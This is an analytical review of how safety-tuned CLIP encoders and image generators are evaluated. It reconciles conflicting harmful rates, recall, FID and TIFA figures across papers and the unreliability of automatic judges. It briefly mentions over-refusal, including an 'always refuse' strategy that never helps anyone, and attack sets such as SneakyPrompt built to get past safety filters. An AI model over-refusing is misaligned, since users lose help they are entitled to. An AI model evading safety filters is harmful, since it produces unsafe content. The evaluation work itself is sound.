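To test an encoder's safety, researchers usually search with an unsafe caption or image. Recall is the share of searches that return the paired safe item, and the harmful rate is the share that return anything unsafe. An encoder that returned the same kitchen photograph for every unsafe caption would have a harmful rate of 0% and a recall of almost 0%. An encoder that returned the right safe image 30% of the time and an unsafe image the other 70% would have much better recall, but it would be too unsafe for a children's search engine.

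D'Incà and colleagues use a third score, which compares only the safe and unsafe versions of the same scene. For unsafe captions from ViSU, Safe-CLIP returned the paired safe image in 8.0% of searches and a harmful image in 51.4%, but it ranked the unsafe version above the safe one 81% of the time. The last two figures can differ because an unrelated safe image often ranks above both versions.

For chat models, researchers count refusals, harmless answers or over-refusals. Suppose a test has 100 questions, each with one image that makes the request dangerous and another that makes it harmless. Four simple strategies would score as follows:

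| Strategy | Refused, dangerous image | Harmless answer, dangerous image | Refused, harmless image | Both answers right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always refuse | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Always describe the picture | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Always help | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Refuse or help, depending on the image | 100% | 100% | 0% | 100% |

A model that only describes pictures would get a perfect score for harmlessness without a single over-refusal, but it would never help anyone.

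Calculating the last column requires a test set that changes only the image, such as VSCBench or the one by Zhou and colleagues. A model's average over all the cases can be much higher than the share of pairs it handles correctly. In Zhou and colleagues' 2024 test, LLaVA 1.6 averaged 50.4% across the safe and unsafe chat situations, but it could have handled both halves correctly in at most 1.7% of the pairs. The maximum for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best model in that test, is 43.5%, though both models are now old.

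### Three harmful rates for Safe-CLIP

Three papers report different harmful rates on the I2P prompts for Stable Diffusion v1.4 with Safe-CLIP's text encoder. The original Safe-CLIP paper (Poppi et al.) reports 22.2%, SafeR-CLIP (Yousaf et al.) reports 16.1%, and ShieldCLIP (Poppi et al.) reports 21.8%.

Some of the difference is arithmetic. The 22.2% is a rate over the whole set of prompts, while the other two figures are averages of the rates for I2P's seven categories. Averaging the original results by category gives 24.0%. Separating the sexual prompts from the other six categories explains more:

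| Prompts | Tests in | Original encoder | Safe-CLIP | SafeR-CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual | Safe-CLIP paper | 24.8% | 15.9% | – |
| Sexual | SafeR-CLIP paper | 24.6% | 1.6% | 1.4% |
| Sexual | ShieldCLIP paper | 24.1% | 13.6% | 10.4% |
| Other six | Safe-CLIP paper | 41.3% | 25.4% | – |
| Other six | SafeR-CLIP paper | 39.2% | 18.6% | 18.4% |
| Other six | ShieldCLIP paper | 40.4% | 23.2% | 18.5% |

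On the other six categories, the SafeR-CLIP and ShieldCLIP papers report nearly the same results for SafeR-CLIP and similar results for the original encoder, so their tests seem comparable. Their results for Safe-CLIP differ, probably because Yousaf and colleagues retrained it with their own settings, which would mean the two teams tested different models under the same name.

The recall results support this explanation. D'Incà and colleagues found that Safe-CLIP retrieved the safe counterpart for 7.9% of unsafe captions and 20.3% of unsafe images, close to the 8.0% and 19.1% in the original paper. The retrained version scored 14.5% and 23.8%.

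The disagreement on sexual prompts is harder to explain. Yousaf and colleagues judged these images with NudeNet alone, while both Poppi teams combined NudeNet with Q16. Adding a second classifier could raise the rates for the safer encoders, but it should also raise the original encoder's rate, and that rate hardly differs between the papers.

Yousaf and colleagues used NudeNet on I2P's sexual prompts again in their 2026 follow-up on image quality. The reported unsafe rate rose from 1.6% to 24.0% for Safe-CLIP and from 1.4% to 17.9% for SafeR-CLIP. The follow-up counts prompts that produced an unsafe image, whereas the earlier test averaged over three images per prompt. This can explain only part of the increase, because if 1.4% of SafeR-CLIP's images were unsafe, at most 4.2% of the prompts could have produced one. The rest of the increase remains unexplained.

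### Disagreements about usefulness

The papers also report different losses in zero-shot classification accuracy for Safe-CLIP. The average drop is 22.1 points in the SafeR-CLIP paper, 18.5 in D'Incà and colleagues' tests and 6.8 in the ShieldCLIP paper. Most of this difference comes from the choice of datasets. D'Incà and colleagues' results give a drop of 20.0 points on the 11 datasets in the SafeR-CLIP paper. On four datasets also used in the ShieldCLIP paper (CIFAR-10, SUN397, Food-101 and Caltech-101), both teams found an average drop of about 10 points. Their results differ on CIFAR-100, where the original CLIP scored 77.3% in one test and 60.7% in the other.

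Safe-CLIP's FID, a measure of image quality, is 15.7 in the ShieldCLIP paper and 33.4 in Yousaf and colleagues' follow-up. The follow-up used 10,000 images instead of 30,000, and FID tends to be higher with fewer images. But this probably doesn't explain most of the gap, because the original generator's FID differs much less between the two papers, at 14.7 and 17.2.

The retrained version of Safe-CLIP may be responsible here too. SafeR-CLIP's average CLIP similarity between prompts and images is almost the same in the two papers (0.228 and 0.224), but Safe-CLIP's is 0.259 in the ShieldCLIP paper and 0.223 in the follow-up. Yousaf and colleagues don't specify which version of Safe-CLIP they used in the follow-up. If they used their retrained version, the original may damage image generation less than their results suggest.

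### Searches with real unsafe images

The largest disagreement is about searches involving the NudeNet photographs. The table shows the share of unsafe results.

| Encoder | Image-to-text, SafeR-CLIP paper | Image-to-text, ShieldCLIP paper | Text-to-image, SafeR-CLIP paper | Text-to-image, ShieldCLIP paper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 94.1% | 65.6% | 99.6% | 57.1% |
| Safe-CLIP | 13.0% | 28.8% | 43.1% | 8.2% |
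| SafeR-CLIP | 10.7% | 70.3% | 27.0% | 0.0% |

The tests must have differed, because even the results for the original CLIP are far apart. They may have used different unsafe captions. In the original Safe-CLIP test, Poppi and colleagues used only captions about sex and nudity with these photographs. Yousaf and colleagues took theirs from the ViSU test set and mention no such filter. Using all 5,000 unsafe captions instead of the roughly 500 about sex and nudity would give an image search many more chances to return something unsafe.

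That could explain the higher image-to-text rate for CLIP, but not the higher text-to-image rate, because a caption about theft should retrieve a nude photograph less often than a caption about nudity. The scoring methods may also differ, since Poppi and colleagues count only the first result, while Yousaf and colleagues report the share of "retrieved items" that are unsafe without giving the number of items per search.

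It is less likely that the results differ because the two teams used different versions of SafeR-CLIP. The I2P results suggest that both used the same text encoder. In LLaVA, the image encoder also reduced unsafe descriptions of the NudeNet photographs by similar amounts, 66% in the SafeR-CLIP paper and 70% in the ShieldCLIP paper.

The ShieldCLIP paper may also compare models tested with different captions. Its results for CLIP on all three sets of real images match those in the 2024 Safe-CLIP paper to the decimal, in both search directions. Poppi and colleagues describe using captions from ViSUv2 as text queries, but that dataset did not exist in 2024, so they probably carried over the older results. If they tested SafeR-CLIP with different captions, its 70.3% can't be compared directly with CLIP's 65.6%, and the table does not establish that SafeR-CLIP is worse than CLIP.

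The sources of the captions may also affect the results, but they can't explain the disagreement, because both papers take their safe candidates from web data and use unsafe ones that are full sentences modelled on COCO captions. An encoder trained on COCO captions might favour such sentences whether or not they are safe. SafeR-CLIP returned unsafe text for only 17.7% of the unsafe images in ViSU, where the safe and unsafe captions have a similar style. The reversal from 10.7% to 70.3% remains unexplained.

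### SafeGround

D’Incà and colleagues object to recall because it combines two abilities, choosing safe content and finding the right scene. An encoder that ranked every safe caption above every unsafe one would be perfectly safe, but its recall could still be 0%. Their alternative, SafeGround, uses only comparisons within a quadruplet $(v, t, v^*, t^*)$. For each caption, it checks whether the safe image is more similar than the unsafe one, and for each image, whether the safe caption is. The score $P$ is 1 if the safe option wins and 0 otherwise. Multiplying the scores shows whether an encoder succeeds on several queries at once:

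$$P_S = P(t)\,P(v), \qquad P_U = P(t^*)\,P(v^*), \qquad GS = P_S\,P_U$$

$P_S$ is the product over the two safe queries, $P_U$ over the two unsafe ones, and $GS$ over all four. Two more products cover the two captions and the two images, respectively. The table shows averages over the ViSU test set for CLIP, Safe-CLIP and Unsafe Weights Manipulation (UWM), D’Incà and colleagues' own method.

| Measure | CLIP | Safe-CLIP | UWM |
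|---|---|---|---|
| Safe caption closer to the safe image | 73.1% | 50.1% | 71.2% |
| Safe image closer to the safe caption | 87.4% | 81.5% | 91.4% |
| Unsafe caption closer to the safe image | 5.2% | 19.0% | 11.7% |
| Unsafe image closer to the safe caption | 7.6% | 34.1% | 20.5% |
| Both safe queries correct ($P_S$) | 67.5% | 45.9% | 67.8% |
| All four correct ($GS$) | 1.2% | 6.4% | 4.5% |
| Zero-shot accuracy, 17 datasets | 72.7% | 54.2% | 61.3% |

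With Safe-CLIP, a safe caption is as likely to match the unsafe image as its own photograph. D'Incà and colleagues suspect that fine-tuning made the encoder forget useful knowledge, but redirection seems a better explanation. Moving the unsafe image towards the photograph would push the share of captions that match the photograph towards 50%. There is also evidence against forgetting, because when all the candidates were safe, Safe-CLIP found the right photograph for a safe caption more often than CLIP did, with a recall of 45.9% compared with 36.8%.

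Damaging an encoder can make it look safer on SafeGround, because an encoder that chose at random would score 50% on every comparison and 6.25% on all four together. This would beat CLIP on unsafe queries and nearly equal Safe-CLIP's $GS$. One variant of UWM raised $GS$ to 13.0% but reduced recall for safe images from 39.8% to 16.2%. Readers need to consider the scores alongside a measure of usefulness, as D'Incà and colleagues do.

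### Changing weights without training

UWM tries to make an encoder safer by changing a few of its existing weights. It first estimates how much signal flows through each weight. For a weight $\theta_{ij}$ from input $i$ to output $j$, in a layer with $n$ inputs $z$ and $m$ outputs, the estimate is

$$\phi_{ij} = \left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} \lVert z_k\rVert\,|\theta_{kj}|\right)\left(\frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m} \lVert z_i\rVert\,|\theta_{ik}|\right)$$

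The first factor is the average signal arriving at the output, and the second is the average signal leaving the input. UWM divides this estimate by the standard deviation of the input, so steadier signals count more. It then averages the result separately over safe and unsafe examples and divides the unsafe average by the safe one. A high ratio means the weight matters more for unsafe content. In each chosen layer, UWM reverses the sign of the weights with the highest ratios, up to 2% of the layer's total score.

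The method avoids training but needs 400 quadruplets for each of ViSU's 20 categories and a search for the best layers to change. It also lowers zero-shot accuracy by 11.4 points, a substantial loss, though smaller than Safe-CLIP's 18.5 points.

In the SafeR-CLIP paper, Yousaf and colleagues reply that UWM "offers limited improvements in safety" and doesn't generalise across tasks. The first objection is fair. When LLaVA described unsafe ViSU images, UWM reduced the share of unsafe descriptions from 31.7% to 21.9%, while Safe-CLIP reduced it to 8.0%. Applying UWM to Safe-CLIP reduced it to 3.5%.

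The second objection is less convincing, because D'Incà and colleagues also improved results on unsafe queries for two smaller CLIP models, CoCa and SigLIP. But some gains were small. In the smallest CLIP model, the share of unsafe captions closer to the safe image rose only from 4.6% to 5.8%. They did not test image generation. Yousaf and colleagues report no SafeGround scores for SafeR-CLIP, so it is unclear whether their method avoids Safe-CLIP's problem with safe queries.

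### Damage that the usual quality scores miss

In their follow-up, Yousaf and colleagues list 12 safety methods for image generators, all of which were evaluated for quality with FID, CLIPScore or both. Neither score directly checks details. In one example, a safety-trained model failed to draw a bird's yellow beak, but its image got a higher CLIPScore than the original model's correct one.

TIFA checks such details with over 25,000 questions about images generated from about 4,000 prompts. The last column of the table shows the success rate averaged over five sets of prompts meant to produce sexual images.

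| Method | FID (lower is better) | CLIPScore | TIFA | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original generator | 17.2 | 26.5 | 76.3 | 67.6% |
| DES | 16.2 | 25.5 | 71.6 | 1.0% |
| AdvUnlearn | 20.7 | 23.9 | 63.1 | 0.4% |
| RECE | 17.5 | 26.0 | 74.8 | 18.1% |
| SafeR-CLIP | 32.3 | 22.4 | 60.7 | 35.1% |
| Safe-CLIP | 33.4 | 22.3 | 60.1 | 38.1% |
| SAGE | 15.9 | 26.4 | 75.4 | 1.2% |

DES is the clearest case of what Yousaf and colleagues call an illusion of high utility, because its FID improved while its TIFA score fell. The term fits Safe-CLIP and SafeR-CLIP less well, because their FID and CLIPScore also got much worse in this test.

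The researchers attribute the loss of accuracy to changes in which prompts are neighbours, as well as to the crowding of harmless prompts. They measure these changes by finding each prompt's five nearest neighbours before and after safety training, then dividing the number that appear in both lists by the number that appear in either. If three of the five remain, the overlap is 3/7, or 0.43. TIFA categories with less overlap tended to lose more accuracy under DES (correlation −0.90). Food had low overlap and the largest loss.

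SAGE, their own method, combines the spread penalty they tested on DES with a second loss that preserves the pattern of similarities between each prompt and its 15 nearest neighbours. The second loss alone raised TIFA from 71.6 to 76.0, almost the original score, but also raised the attack success rate from 1.0% to 1.7%. With both losses, TIFA was 75.4 and the attack success rate was 1.2%. This is strong evidence that safety training does not have to damage detail this much, at least for sexual content.

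### Automatic judges

Most of these results depend on other models to classify content as harmful, and those models often disagree. The share of I2P prompts classified as unsafe ranges from 12.1% with Llama 3.1 to 52.8% with a DistilBERT classifier. Results can differ even with the same model. GPT-3.5 flagged 13.9% of these prompts in the Safe-CLIP paper and 22.4% in the ShieldCLIP paper, where it was instructed to flag any text that even minimally mentions one of 28 categories of harm.

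Papers also disagree on how often LLaVA's descriptions of the NudeNet photographs are unsafe. When LLaVA used its original image encoder, GPT-3.5 judged 62.6% of the descriptions unsafe in the Safe-CLIP paper, and Llama 3.1 judged 75.5% unsafe in the SafeR-CLIP paper. In the ShieldCLIP paper, a description counted as unsafe if either judge flagged it, yet the rate was only 58.6%. Two judges can't flag fewer descriptions than one of them alone, so the photographs, descriptions or instructions must have differed. Comparing results within a paper is therefore much more reliable than comparing them between papers.

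The choice of judge can also change which method looks safer. SneakyPrompt is a set of about 200 prompts designed to get past safety filters. On these prompts, NudeNet and Q16 flagged 11.7% of images generated with Safe-CLIP and 12.7% of those generated with SafeR-CLIP, while LlavaGuard flagged 12.2% for Safe-CLIP and 4.4% for SafeR-CLIP.

Very low measured rates of harmful images are especially uncertain. Suppose a judge detects 90% of harmful images and wrongly flags 2% of harmless ones. A generator that never produced a harmful image would have a measured rate of 2.0%, and one with a true rate of 3% would have a measured rate of 4.6%. Differences of one or two percentage points between the best methods may therefore come from the judge's mistakes, and someone would need to check the flagged images to find out.

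### Generated test images and the models tested

ViSU, ViSUv2 and NSFWCaps all contain images from the same generator, a version of Stable Diffusion XL adapted for explicit content, so they are less independent than they seem. Only ViSUv2 also includes images from a second generator. An encoder that has learned to recognise the shared generator's style could do well on all three datasets. The real photographs avoid this problem, but they have no matching safe versions, so they can't be used to test relevance.

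Most of the encoder results come from one CLIP model, ViT-L/14, because Stable Diffusion v1.4 uses its text encoder and LLaVA can use its image encoder. Results for one generator may not carry over to another. In the ShieldCLIP tests, DES had a harmful rate of 3.9% on I2P with Stable Diffusion v1.4 but 16.3% with Stable Diffusion XL. The only version of DES available for Stable Diffusion XL's second text encoder was one that its developers had trained on sexual content alone.

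Most of the chat-model results come from models with 7 to 13 billion parameters. Outside researchers can't retrain the leading commercial models because they don't have the weights, so only the companies that build those models can test whether contrastive training helps them.
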